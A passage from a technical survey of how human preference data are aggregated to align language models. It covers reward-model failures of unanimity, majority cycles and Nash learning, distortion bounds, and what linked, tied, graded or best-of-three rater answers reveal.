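*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the cause with an example that needs only one rater. Each response has two features, with values (1, 0) for response A, (0, 0) for B and (−0.01, 0.01) for C. A rater who weights the features at 0.5 and 1 values the responses at 0.5, 0 and 0.005, and so prefers A to C and C to B.

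When we fit a linear reward whose weights have a limited overall size, the loss falls most if A scores far above both other responses, which requires putting nearly all the weight on the first feature. B then scores 0 and C about −0.01, even though the rater prefers C to B. Weights in the rater's proportions would rank all three correctly, but A's lead would be less than half as large. B and C are so alike that ranking them correctly hardly reduces the loss.

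When several raters disagree about a pair of responses, the loss penalises a wide gap between their scores in either direction, which keeps the weights small without anyone having to impose a limit. Training then widens the gaps that reduce the loss most, so the ranking may not reflect a unanimous preference between two similar responses.

More flexible reward models can fail in the same way. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one, under certain limits on the networks' parameters. The counterexamples become more elaborate as the model becomes more flexible. The one for polynomials of degree ten uses 112 responses and two groups of raters who disagree about every pair except one. Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that linear rewards respect unanimity if the compared pairs differ in every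 direction of the feature space equally often and by the same amount. This suggests that developers could reduce the problem by choosing pairs more carefully, though no real dataset is that regular.

Nobody has measured how often trained reward models make this mistake. In these constructions, the two responses that everyone ranks the same way have almost identical features, so the mistake may often be minor. Large groups of raters are also rarely unanimous. Hollender and Kraiczy consider the result more relevant to methods such as constitutional AI, in which a few written principles replace raters. A response judged by such a method could get a lower score than another even if it is more helpful, more honest and less harmful.

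### Majority cycles and Nash learning

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. Suppose a third of raters rank A over B over C, a third rank B over C over A, and a third rank C over A over B. Two-thirds of all raters prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. Each rater is consistent, but the majority preferences form a circle, known as a Condorcet cycle.

No set of scores can reproduce a cycle. In a Bradley–Terry model, a win rate of two-thirds requires a gap of 0.69 points, so A would have to score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. It would make the same predictions if the raters were indifferent, even though they form three camps with strong and different views.

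Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that the number of cycles a reward model faces depends on how finely it distinguishes responses. If it can't distinguish A from C, it has no cycle to fit, but it loses detail. They divide the model's error into a part due to lost detail and a part due to preferences that no scores can fit. In tests on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, richer representations reduced the error from lost detail but increased the error from preferences that no scores can fit, and total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. Cycles alone can't explain the rise in total error beyond that level, though, because a richer model can always ignore the extra detail, so its best possible fit is at least as good as a coarser model's.

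One way to deal with a cycle is to choose a mixture of responses instead of a single winner. A maximal lottery assigns probabilities to the responses so that, if we draw one response from it and one from any other lottery, raters prefer the maximal lottery's response at least half the time. Such a lottery always exists, by the same theorem that guarantees an unbeatable strategy in rock-paper-scissors. In the cycle above, it gives each response a probability of one third.

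The probabilities needn't be equal. Suppose 55% of raters prefer A to B, 65% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. The maximal lottery then picks A half the time, B a third of the time and C a sixth of the time. Borda's rule would pick B every time, and 55% of raters would prefer a rival model that always wrote A. Against the lottery, no rival can win more than 50% of comparisons on average.

The maximal lottery always picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. In the first example, it would choose A whether or not C was available. Exact copies of a response don't change the lottery either, but Halpern and colleagues note that near-duplicates can, however similar they are.

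Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies this idea to the training of language models. Its reward model is replaced by a preference model, which reads two responses together and predicts the chance that a rater prefers the first. Because it doesn't assign separate scores, it can represent cycles. Training then looks for a policy π that does as well as possible against its strongest opponent π′:

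maximise over π the minimum over π′ of P(π beats π′) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ · KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

P(π beats π′) is the chance that a rater prefers a response from π to one from π′. The other terms penalise both policies for drifting from the starting model, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither policy can do better by changing alone. With a fixed list of responses and no penalty, this equilibrium is the maximal lottery. For a real language model, developers approximate it through self-play, in which the policy competes with versions of itself.

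Mixing responses in this way doesn't give each group of raters a share proportional to its size. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) consider raters who split 51% to 49% between two responses. With no penalty for drift, both RLHF and NLHF produce the majority's response every time. If two points of support shift to the other response, both methods switch to it entirely. The maximal lottery can also lower a response's probability when some raters move it up in their rankings, which Borda's rule never does.

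### How much average welfare can be lost

We can compare the two methods by how good their policies are for raters. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses average welfare, the mean utility of a policy's responses across all raters. A method's distortion is the highest average welfare any policy could achieve divided by the average welfare the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 means the method always achieves the highest possible average welfare, while a distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, it achieves only half.

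Their analysis gives each rater their own utilities between 0 and 1 and allows for some randomness in their choices. A rater with utilities u(y) and u(z) prefers y to z with probability

σ(η · (u(y) − u(z))).

The number η describes how closely choices follow utilities. At η = 0, raters choose at random. At η = 4.6, a rater who compares the best possible response with the worst possible one picks the better one 99% of the time. When η is very large, raters almost always pick the response they like better, even if the difference is slight. (Gölz and colleagues write β for this number, which has nothing to do with the price of drift.)

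Some loss is unavoidable if each rater makes only one comparison. Suppose η = 4.6 and there are many responses. A minority of 19% values one special response at 1 and all the others at 0. The other 81% value the special response at 0 and all the others at 0.1. When the special response is compared with any other, the minority chooses it 99% of the time and the majority 39% of the time, so it wins 50% of the time overall. All other pairs also split evenly, so the win rates don't show that one response is special. But its average utility is 0.19, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. Any method that uses only these win rates has to guess, and will most likely achieve less than half the possible welfare.

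The loss arises because choices understate strong preferences. The minority cares ten times as much as the majority, but its choices are only about four times as far from an even split. By refining this example, Gölz and colleagues prove that with one comparison per rater, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is about 2.34 at η = 4.6 and approaches η/2 as η grows. It may seem strange that the guarantee gets worse as raters become more reliable. But as Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, explain, perfectly reliable choices no longer reveal how strong a preference is. A rater who sometimes picks the worse response is more likely to do so when the difference is small, and this randomness carries information.

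NLHF achieves the best possible guarantee. The proof begins with two straight lines that enclose the curve of σ. Its slope at zero is 1/4, and its average slope between 0 and η is ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η. For any two policies, the win rate of the first is then at most

½ + η · (¼ · welfare of the first − ℓ · welfare of the second).

Let the first policy be the NLHF policy and the second be the one with the highest average welfare. By design, the NLHF policy has a win rate of at least ½ against any opponent. The expression in brackets therefore can't be negative, and the highest possible welfare is at most 1/(4ℓ) times that of the NLHF policy. This ratio equals the lower bound above.

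For standard RLHF, the guarantees are weaker. The table gives the worst-case distortion that Gölz and colleagues derive for large η:

| Situation | Standard RLHF | NLHF |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on drift from the starting model | between about η and η²/4 | about η/2 |
| Limited drift | can grow exponentially with η | about η/2 |
| Responses in a pair not chosen independently | no upper limit | about η/2 |

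Without a limit on drift from the starting model, RLHF picks the response with the highest Borda score. At η = 4.6, its distortion is between 2.34 and 5.5. The exponential case arises when raters mostly judged responses that the policy rarely writes. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve a response C, which most raters love but the starting model hardly ever produces. The limit on drift prevents the policy from writing C often, so it has to choose between A and B. The reward model scores these two mainly by how often they beat C. If a tiny minority loves B, B may lose to C slightly less often than A does, and RLHF will favour B even though A has far higher average welfare.

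This case should worry developers who train on public datasets, because many of those contain responses from other companies' models. It doesn't apply if raters judge the starting model's own output. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large RLHF's distortion can be in that situation, apart from a lower bound of about η when drift has no limit.

The same analysis applies to leaderboards. Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous models, ranks models with a single Bradley–Terry fit. Its top model could therefore be worth much less to the average user than a lower-ranked one. The site also shows new and highly ranked models more often, and Gölz and colleagues warn that such uneven pairing can make the ranking even less reliable.

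These bounds describe the worst possible population, and losses with real raters may be much smaller. Brodkey and colleagues tested NLHF on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring welfare with other people's ratings. Even in the group of drinkers that fared worst, the distortion averaged 1.28, so they got 78% of the welfare that the best single mixture of coffees would have given them. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced the distortion to 1.08. Choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing an answer, so the experiment is only a rough guide to language models.

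The lower bound of about η/2 applies to every method only when each rater makes a single comparison. When raters make two or more comparisons each, Gölz and colleagues can prove it only for methods that give little weight to a response that loses a majority vote against every other response. In the example with the special response, a developer who could see which comparisons came from the same rater might notice that a fifth of raters choose that response nearly every time.

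## What linking several answers to the same rater reveals

Win rates don't measure how strongly raters prefer a response. If 60 of 100 raters prefer response A to response B by 0.1 on a utility scale from 0 to 1, and the other 40 prefer B by 0.9, A wins 60% of the votes even though B's average utility is 0.30 higher. If every rater instead prefers their favourite by 0.5, A still wins 60% of the votes but now has the higher average utility.

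How inconsistently raters choose gives some information about how strongly they prefer a reply, but pooling their answers loses too much of it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reply that 90% of raters slightly prefer to the alternative, by half a point on the Bradley–Terry scale. The other 10% find it offensive and put it 10.5 points below the alternative. The majority chooses the reply 62% of the time and the minority almost never does, so it wins 56% of comparisons, although its average score is 0.6 points lower than the alternative's. It would also win 56% if every rater preferred it by 0.24 points, so standard training gives it a lead of 0.24 points in both cases.

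The win rate doesn't determine the average lead because the logistic curve flattens. Halpern and colleagues point out that it would if the chance of choosing a response rose in a straight line with its lead. On the logistic curve, a lead of 3 points raises the chance from 50% to 95%, and the next 7.5 points add less than five percentage points. If the offended minority disliked the reply by 3 points instead of 10.5, the reply's win rate would rise by only half a percentage point, but it would now have the higher average score.

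Shirali and colleagues prove that, with at least two responses and two types of rater, no method that uses only anonymous comparisons can be relied on to rank responses by average utility better than chance. The proof covers any continuous curve relating a response's lead in utility to the probability that a rater chooses it. A straight line doesn't avoid the problem, because the proof allows leads of any size and the line can't continue past a probability of 100%.

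Real opinions can produce the same divergence. The Pew Research Center asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. Shirali and colleagues treated the four answers as competing responses and estimated each answer's utility for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else from the share of each group that chose it. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility. The answer next to it on the scale had the highest average win rate, although it was only the second or third choice of every group. The researchers selected this question as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. The utilities also depend on an assumed link between answer shares and preferences.

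Linked data, in which several answers can be traced to the same rater, can recover part of what pooling loses.

### Asking the same rater the same question twice

Pooled comparisons also hide how much raters differ. Saravanan and colleagues describe what they hide by supposing that each rater has a fixed chance of preferring A, of preferring B, and of having no preference. Call the chance of preferring A minus the chance of preferring B the rater's lean. It is 1 for someone who always prefers A and −1 for someone who always prefers B. Three numbers then summarise the whole group's view of the two responses:

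- the direction μ, which is the average lean across raters;
- the persistent disagreement τ, which is the variance of the lean across raters;
- the non-binary share α, which is the average chance of having no preference, whether because the responses seem equally good or because the rater can't compare them.

Suppose raters without a preference toss a fair coin when the interface forces them to choose. A's win rate is then (1 + μ)/2. Saravanan and colleagues prove that pooled forced choices determine μ but neither of the other two numbers. Every combination that satisfies

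α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ²

is compatible with the same data. If A wins 60% of comparisons, μ is 0.2. The non-binary share could then be anything from 0 to 0.8, and persistent disagreement anything from 0 to 0.96. More data of the same kind don't narrow these ranges. Suppose two populations have the same win rate, but one calls for averaging out noise and the other for adapting the model to each user. Any rule that chooses between these remedies from pooled data will be wrong at least half the time in one of the populations.

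The assumption that undecided raters choose as if by flipping a fair coin is optimistic. If they tend to pick whichever response appears first, the win rate may no longer determine even μ.

A repeated question determines τ. Score each answer 1 for A and −1 for B, and suppose a rater with lean m answers the same question twice, independently. Each answer averages m, so the product of the two averages m². Across all raters, the average of m² is μ² + τ, because the mean of a square equals the square of the mean plus the variance. For two different raters, the product averages only μ². Two answers disagree when their product is −1, so the chance of disagreement is half of 1 minus the average product:

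two different raters: (1 − μ²)/2

one rater asked twice: (1 − μ² − τ)/2

The gap between the two rates is τ/2. In each of the following populations, A wins 60% of comparisons:

| Population | Two different raters disagree | One rater asked twice disagrees | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone answers at random with 60–40 odds | 48% | 48% | 0 |
| 20% always choose A and the rest toss a coin | 48% | 40% | 0.16 |
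| Camps of 62.5% and 37.5%, whose members choose their favourite 90% of the time | 48% | 18% | 0.60 |
| Fixed camps of 60% and 40% | 48% | 0% | 0.96 |

Raters disagree with each other 48% of the time in every row, so this rate adds no information beyond the win rate. We can tell the populations apart only by how often raters disagree with their own earlier answers.

Repeated answers from the same rater don't show how many raters have no preference. In the second row, 80% of raters have none, but all the figures in that row would be the same if half of all raters chose A 80% of the time and the other half chose it 40% of the time. To tell these two populations apart, the developer would have to let raters decline to choose.

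The formula also assumes that a rater's two answers are independent apart from the rater's own lean. Memory would break this assumption. Suppose everyone answers at random with 60–40 odds, but half of them remember their first answer and repeat it. Two answers from the same rater would then differ only 24% of the time, and the formula would give a τ of 0.48 even though the raters have no persistent disagreement. A long interval between the two answers reduces this error but gives people more time to change their minds, which lowers the estimate of τ.

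Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on synthetic data generated from the populations in their proofs. For each comparison, they simulated 512 pooled answers and between 2 and 64 repeats, and checked whether a simple rule chose the right remedy. With pooled answers alone, the rule did little better than guessing. With repeats, it detected persistent disagreement but mixed up raters who had no preference with raters who answered erratically. These tests confirm the algebra, but they don't show whether real people's repeated answers meet its assumptions.

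Estimating τ for a single prompt takes many repeats. A developer who wants only the average across a dataset can spread the repeats over many prompts, because the average gap between the two rates is still half the average τ. With 500 repeats, as in the project whose cost Ghafouri and colleagues put at $250, the developer could estimate the same-rater rate to within about four percentage points and the average τ to within about 0.08. That is precise enough to tell whether a dataset's disagreement is mostly noise, but it doesn't show which prompts divide people.

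### Asking the same rater two different questions

In existing linked datasets, the same person rarely repeats a comparison but makes many different ones. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) analyses how much a developer can learn from one or two such comparisons per rater.

In this model, a list of numbers describes the features of each response, and each rater gives every feature a weight. A response's utility for a rater is the weighted sum of its features. The squares of each rater's weights add up to 1, so raters differ in what they care about but not in how much they care in total. The developer can draw as many new raters as needed from a large population. For any combination of features, the developer can find a prompt and two responses that differ in exactly that combination.

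Under these assumptions, one comparison per rater is enough to determine the average weights. Let q be the list of differences between the two responses' features, and let the developer choose its direction at random. Record q if the rater prefers the first response and zero otherwise. For any one rater, the average of these records points in the direction of that rater's weights, because q is as likely to deviate from that direction on one side as on the other, and the deviations cancel out. Its length depends only on the number of features, so

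average record = c · average weights,

where c is a known constant, about 0.32 when there are two features. No rater has to answer more than once, because each person's single answer adds to the same average. Since utility is a weighted sum, the average weights give the average utility of every response, including responses that nobody has judged.

One comparison per rater can't determine the variance in raters' tastes. Suppose half the raters in one population want frank replies, half want gentle ones, and length hardly matters. In another population, half want long replies, half want short ones, and frankness hardly matters. In both, each rater has a counterpart with exactly opposite tastes, so every comparison splits 50–50, and the pooled data can't show whether people will disagree about frankness or length.

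Two linked answers show whether raters care about frankness or length. Each rater chooses between a long frank reply and a short gentle one, and then between a short frank reply and a long gentle one. Raters who care about frankness will choose the frank reply both times or the gentle reply both times, while those who care about length will choose one of each. Each comparison still splits 50–50 in both populations, but the pairs of answers are completely different.

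The variance matters to a developer who wants to avoid leaving some people badly served. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that has a utility of 2 for everyone with one that has a utility of 3 for half the raters and 1 for the other half. Both average 2, and raters would split evenly between them in a direct comparison. The developer could favor the first response by subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from each average, but this requires knowing the variance.

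Ge and colleagues also prove that two comparisons per rater determine the whole distribution of weights, not just its average and variance. A single comparison divides all possible sets of weights into two halves and measures the share of raters in each. Combining these shares across different comparisons gives how many more raters hold any given set of weights than hold its exact opposite, but not how many hold either one. Two equally large camps with opposite weights therefore can't be detected from one comparison per rater.

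A second answer from the same rater supplies the missing information. A distribution can be described by its moments, which here are averages of products of a rater's weights. First moments involve one weight, second moments involve two, and so on. Single comparisons determine all the moments with an odd number of factors. Any product with an even number of factors splits into two products with odd numbers of factors, such as one and three for a product of four. Pairing a rater's two answers therefore makes it possible to estimate the even moments too, and all the moments together determine the distribution.

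In the paper's guarantees, the number of raters needed to estimate the average weights grows in proportion to the number of features. It grows only slightly faster for the second moments, with two comparisons from each rater. Halving the guaranteed error takes four times as many raters for the average weights, but 16 times as many for the standard deviation, because the standard deviation is the square root of the variance.

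Estimating higher moments can take many more raters. For a moment with four factors, the number of raters proven to be enough grows with the square of the number of features if each rater makes four comparisons, and with the fourteenth power if each makes two. With two comparisons each, doubling the number of features multiplies that number of raters by about 16,000. These are upper bounds, and a better method might need fewer people. Still, language models represent text with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so the result on the whole distribution is more about what the data determine in principle than what a developer could estimate. The paper contains no experiments.

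### When one comparison per rater is enough

Ge and colleagues' result about the average seems to contradict Shirali and colleagues' proof that anonymous comparisons can't rank responses by average utility. Noise in raters' answers doesn't explain the conflict, because both papers allow for it. Ge and colleagues extend their results to raters who choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. In that extension, noise only weakens the signal, so the developer needs more raters.

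The results differ because Ge and colleagues put all raters on one scale and let the developer ask about any combination of features. In their model, someone who hardly distinguishes A from B must care about something else, and other questions can reveal this. In the earlier example, 60 raters prefer A by 0.1 and 40 prefer B by 0.9. Suppose A is a frank reply and B is a gentle reply of the same length. The 60 hardly care about frankness, so they must care a great deal about length. Suppose half of them like long replies and half like short ones. If the frank reply becomes slightly longer, so that the difference in length is a fifth of the difference in frankness, the 30 who like short replies switch to the gentle one, and the frank reply's share falls from 60% to 30%.

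If everyone had instead preferred their favourite by 0.5, the change in length wouldn't have outweighed anyone's preference, and the frank reply would have kept its 60%. The two populations give the same win rate for the original comparison but different win rates for the altered one, so a developer could tell them apart with pooled data, even if every answer came from a different person.

This reasoning fails without a common scale. Suppose the utilities of the 40 raters who prefer the gentle reply by 0.9 were all a tenth as large. If these raters always choose what they like better, they would still answer every possible question the same way. But they would prefer the gentle reply by only 0.09, and the frank reply would have the higher average utility. Shirali and colleagues allow raters' utilities to differ in scale this way, so their impossibility result applies.

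A common scale is partly a moral choice, because it gives equal influence to someone who cares a lot about the model's replies and someone who hardly cares, much as an election gives each person one vote. The Bradley–Terry scale instead measures strength of preference by consistency, so raters with steady choices count as caring more than raters whose choices vary. That may be reasonable if people choose carefully when something matters to them, but it is less so if some raters are just tired or in a hurry.

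A common scale isn't enough if the developer can't choose the questions freely. In the example that opens this section, all utilities lie between 0 and 1, but votes on A and B alone don't reveal which is better on average. The same limitation explains the lower bound on distortion that Gölz and colleagues prove for raters who make one comparison each. They also assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1, but they don't assume that responses share features, so a rater's view of one response implies little about that rater's view of another.

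Developers have some freedom to choose questions because they can prompt a model to write responses that differ in particular ways. But a model's ordinary responses to the same request tend to be alike, and developers can't learn from comparisons how people feel about a feature that never varies. It is also hard to make a reply franker without changing anything else. Ge and colleagues leave open what a developer can learn from a restricted set of questions.

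Their model also requires utility to rise or fall steadily with each feature. A rater who likes medium-length replies best doesn't fit the model unless the features include something like distance from a medium length. So with real responses, one comparison per rater may give a useful estimate of average utility, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

### Using linked answers in training

Shirali and colleagues show how paired answers can improve direct preference optimisation. The standard method assumes that the win rate equals σ(g), where g is the average lead of one response over another. When raters differ, the win rate is really the average of σ over their individual leads. A closer approximation is

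win rate ≈ σ(g) + ½ · σ″(g) · V,

where V is the variance of the lead across raters and σ″ measures how sharply the logistic curve bends at g. Suppose half the raters are indifferent between two responses and half prefer the first by 2 points. The average lead is 1 point, V is 1, and the first response wins 69% of comparisons. Standard training would interpret this as a lead of 0.80 points. The corrected formula predicts a win rate of 68.6% for a lead of 1 point, so a model trained with it should end up close to the true average.

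Estimating V requires linked data. Shirali and colleagues prove that anonymous data aren't enough for a broad class of estimators that includes most practical methods. They propose training an additional model on pairs of comparisons, with both comparisons in a pair made by the same person. The model predicts how likely a rater is to prefer a given response in both. The developer can then enter the same comparison twice to estimate how often one rater would choose the same response both times. If the model generalises well enough from pairs of different questions, no rater has to answer the same question twice.

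Subtracting the square of the win rate from this estimate gives the variance in raters' chances of choosing the response. This variance is a quarter of Saravanan and colleagues' τ, so the two papers measure the same disagreement in different ways. Dividing the variance by the square of the logistic curve's slope at g gives an estimate of V.

The correction works best when raters' leads are close together. In the example of the offensive reply, the average lead is −0.6 points and the variance is 10.9. With these values, the formula predicts a win rate of 72%, but the actual rate is 56%. Two answers per rater show the average and spread of people's choices, but someone who dislikes a reply and someone who finds it unbearable make almost the same choices.

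Shirali and colleagues tested the correction only in a small simulation with 40 prompts and 40 responses arranged in a circle. Three equally common types of simulated rater liked responses at different points on the circle. The responses with the highest average utility were near the two outer types' favourites, but standard direct preference optimisation favoured the middle type's. With the correction, it favoured responses near the outer types' favourites instead. The resulting policy was even closer to the best one when the researchers made the correction stronger than their theory implies it should be.

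Their test on a real language model used much richer information than linked pairs. In this method, one rater of every type judges each pair of responses, and training uses only the pairs on which all types agree. These pairs are enough to recover the average lead, even though the disagreements are discarded. Suppose one type prefers A by 2 points and another prefers B by 1 point. Both choose A 23.7% of the time and both choose B 8.7% of the time. The natural logarithm of the ratio of these chances is 1, which equals A's 2-point lead minus B's 1-point lead. Dividing by the number of types gives the average, half a point. The method accounts for this division by multiplying the score gap in the logistic loss by the number of types.

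The researchers relabelled Anthropic's public dataset of helpful and harmless conversations with the choices of three simulated types of rater, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on these labels. When a randomly chosen type labelled each pair, as in ordinary pooled data, the reward model ranked 89.6% of test pairs in the same order as the true average utility. Direct preference optimisation did so for 67.4%. Training on labels the types agreed on raised these figures to 93.9% and 71.7%.

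These gains show what complete information about simulated raters can achieve, and they aren't evidence for paired answers. The types differed only in their preference about length. The researchers also kept drawing new answers from all three types until the types agreed, so every pair of responses got a label. A real project would usually have to discard pairs on which people disagreed. If two types had opposite preferences of 3 points, they would agree on only 9% of pairs. This waste is hard to avoid. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types and Bradley–Terry choices, any loss of this kind that reliably finds the best policy must ignore every pair on which the types disagree.

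The proposed alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type of rater, average the models' scores, and use the averages to relabel the comparisons before training the policy. This makes use of the disputed pairs, but the developer has to know each rater's type and train several reward models instead of one.

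## Answer formats other than a forced choice between two

A developer can change the question so that each answer gives more information, in addition to linking several answers to the same rater. A rater can call a tie, say how much better the preferred response is, pick the best of three, or judge each response separately. The developer can also record how long the rater takes to decide. These methods can show whether raters are indifferent, how strong their preferences are, whether they divide into camps, and which responses they agree are acceptable, but most depend on raters using the answer options in roughly the same way.

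### Ties and abstentions

The smallest change is to let raters call a tie or decline to choose. In the example of the frank and gentle replies about a troubled marriage, a hundred indifferent raters would now call a tie, while two groups of fifty with firm opposing preferences would still split 50–50. Saravanan and colleagues prove that this option reveals the non-binary share α, the share of answers that use it. It also reveals the direction μ, the share preferring A minus the share preferring B. The developer no longer has to assume that undecided raters are equally likely to pick either reply.

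Letting raters abstain by calling a tie doesn't reveal persistent disagreement. If nobody abstains and the choices split evenly, the raters may belong to two fixed camps or may all be answering erratically, and the developer has to repeat questions to tell which. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a rule that used abstentions without repeats confused these two cases, while a rule that used both usually chose the right remedy. To guarantee the same reliability, the developer needs only a sixteenth as many answers with an abstention option as pairs of repeated answers.

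The share of non-binary answers still combines different reactions. It includes raters who find two replies equally good and raters who can't compare them, although only the first group would be happy with either reply. An interface would need separate buttons to distinguish the two groups.

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025), 33 raters compared 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpful and harmless conversations, and expressed no preference in 20% of their judgements. A forced choice would have recorded each of these judgements as a win for one of the two responses.

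Developers often discard ties, because the Bradley–Terry model has no place for them. The developers of Llama 3, for example, left out pairs with similar responses when they used direct preference optimisation, according to Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. The paper adapts two statistical models from 1967 and 1970 that do allow ties. In the older one, a rater notices a difference only if it exceeds a threshold t, so that

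P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′) − t),

and the chance of a tie is whatever remains after both responses' chances of winning. With t at 1.1, two responses with equal scores tie half the time. A lead of two points gives a 71% chance of winning, a 25% chance of a tie and a 4% chance of losing.

Chen and colleagues tested these models on translation and summarisation. They created the tied pairs automatically, for example by choosing two translations with nearly the same score on a quality measure. Adding these pairs to ordinary direct preference optimisation, with the slightly better text as the winner, made the results worse. With the two models that allow ties, adding the pairs didn't worsen the results and kept the policy closer to the starting model. But no rater had declared these ties, so the experiments don't show what to do when people call a tie because they can't compare two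 responses.

These models also use the same threshold for every pair, so they predict that two responses with equal scores will tie half the time, whether the raters are indifferent or split into two opposing camps that never call a tie. These cases can be distinguished from the raters' answers but not from the trained scores.

### Graded answers

Raters can also say how strongly they prefer one response over the other, as they did for MultiPref and HelpSteer3-Preference. This takes little extra time, since they have already read both responses. Ge and colleagues prove that, in their linear model, one graded answer per rater can determine the whole distribution of the weights that raters give to different features. Without graded answers, this takes two linked comparisons per rater.

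Grades keep opposite camps from cancelling out. In the earlier example, one population was divided over frankness and another over length, and both split 50–50 in every plain comparison. If raters can also say how much better a reply is, about half of the first population will rate a frank reply much better than a gentle one of the same length, but almost nobody in the second will.

Two raters with opposite weights always give opposite answers to a plain comparison, but both may say no when asked whether one response is much better. The share who say yes therefore depends on how much people care about the difference. The proof recovers the moments of the distribution in order, using the lower ones to find the next. This can fail at isolated values of the threshold for "much better", but any threshold between 0 and 1 works for the average and the variance.

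The theorem requires more control over the questions than the result for plain comparisons, because the developer must know how far apart two responses are as well as which features differ. All raters must also use the same threshold, which is doubtful. Suppose everyone prefers the frank reply by 0.5, but half of them call any lead above 0.3 "much better" and the other half only leads above 0.7. Everyone chooses the frank reply, and half call it much better. The answers would be the same if everyone had a threshold of 0.5 and half preferred the frank reply by 0.9 and half by 0.1. A developer who assumed a shared threshold would therefore mistake a difference in how raters use words for a difference in taste.

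Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) show in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that grades can also make ordinary training more accurate. They assume that the grades, converted to numbers between 0 and 1, average out to the true chance that a rater prefers the response. Suppose that chance is 60%. Binary labels are then 1 for 60% of raters and 0 for the rest, so the average of a small sample can easily be far from 60%. If every rater instead answers "slightly better", and the developer records this as 0.6, the average is the same without the noise. In their experiments, finer grades improved reward models on both familiar and unfamiliar data, and including some ties also helped. This is consistent with the damage that Chen and colleagues saw, because their training data presented near-ties as clear wins.

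Even a less noisy average can hide disagreement between raters. If half of them call a response much better and half call it much worse, the average is 0.5, the same as if everyone had called a tie. A developer has to look at the grades before averaging them to find such pairs, as Zhang and colleagues did when they counted pairs with significant preferences on both sides.

### Choosing the best of three

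Asking raters to pick the best of three replies can distinguish populations that look identical in pairwise comparisons. Suppose two replies are frank and one is gentle. In one population, everyone picks at random. In another, half the raters prefer either frank reply to the gentle one, half prefer the gentle reply, and all are indifferent between the two frank ones. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50 in both populations. But if each rater picks the best of the three, each reply gets a third of the choices in the first population, while in the second the gentle reply gets half and the frank ones get a quarter each.

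A rater who picks the best of three replies in effect makes two comparisons at once, since the chosen reply beats both of the others. We know both comparisons come from the same person, even if the rater is anonymous and never returns. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses a theorem from economics to show that one such choice per rater is enough to determine how tastes are distributed across the population.

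The theorem again assumes that utility is linear and that raters choose according to the three-way version of the Bradley–Terry model. The responses must vary in many ways, including by small amounts, and which responses raters see must not depend on their tastes. Very extreme tastes must be rare enough that the moments of the distribution of tastes determine the distribution. Unlike the analysis by Ge and colleagues, the theorem doesn't require all raters to care equally in total, because the Bradley–Terry assumption sets the scale.

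Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea with simulated raters of three personality types, two of them exact opposites. Each rater chose once from phrases such as "act wild and crazy", and the researchers trained one model for each type they detected. With choices between two phrases, the best model for each of the opposite types predicted 51.5% and 55.0% of that type's preferences. With choices among three, it predicted 58.4% for both. The third type's figure fell from 65.1% to 63.4%. Models trained with knowledge of each rater's type reached 76.0% and 77.3% for the opposite types. Adding a third phrase helped, but the method was still far from recovering the types, even though the simulated raters fitted its assumptions.

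#### Which responses the same people like

Best-of-three choices can also show whether people who like one response tend to like another. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) assume that the utilities of a fixed list of items follow a normal distribution, described by their averages and correlations. They prove that best-of-three choices can determine the correlations but pairwise win rates can't. If all the averages are equal, for instance, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations are.

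These correlations matter to a developer who wants to offer users several responses. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues illustrate this with a survey of sushi preferences. A standard model, which ignores correlations, recommended two kinds of tuna for a two-item menu. But people who like one kind tend to like the other, so the second adds little. The model trained on best-of-three choices recommended tuna and sea urchin. Sea urchin divides people, but it appeals to many who don't want tuna. More people in the test group found their favourite on this menu than on the tuna-only one.

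The same model did less well at predicting choices. The researchers gave several models a person's ranking of four items and had them predict which of two other items the person would prefer. In simulated data with equal averages and strong correlations, the model trained on pairs was right 50% of the time and the model trained on best-of-three choices was right 79% of the time. On the sushi data with complete rankings, pairwise training scored 65%, best-of-three training 68%, and the standard model 66%. On jokes and films, best-of-three training beat pairwise training by one to five percentage points, but the standard model did about as well. The larger gains are therefore over a model whose data could not determine its correlations, and they are little help in deciding whether a developer should give up simple scores.

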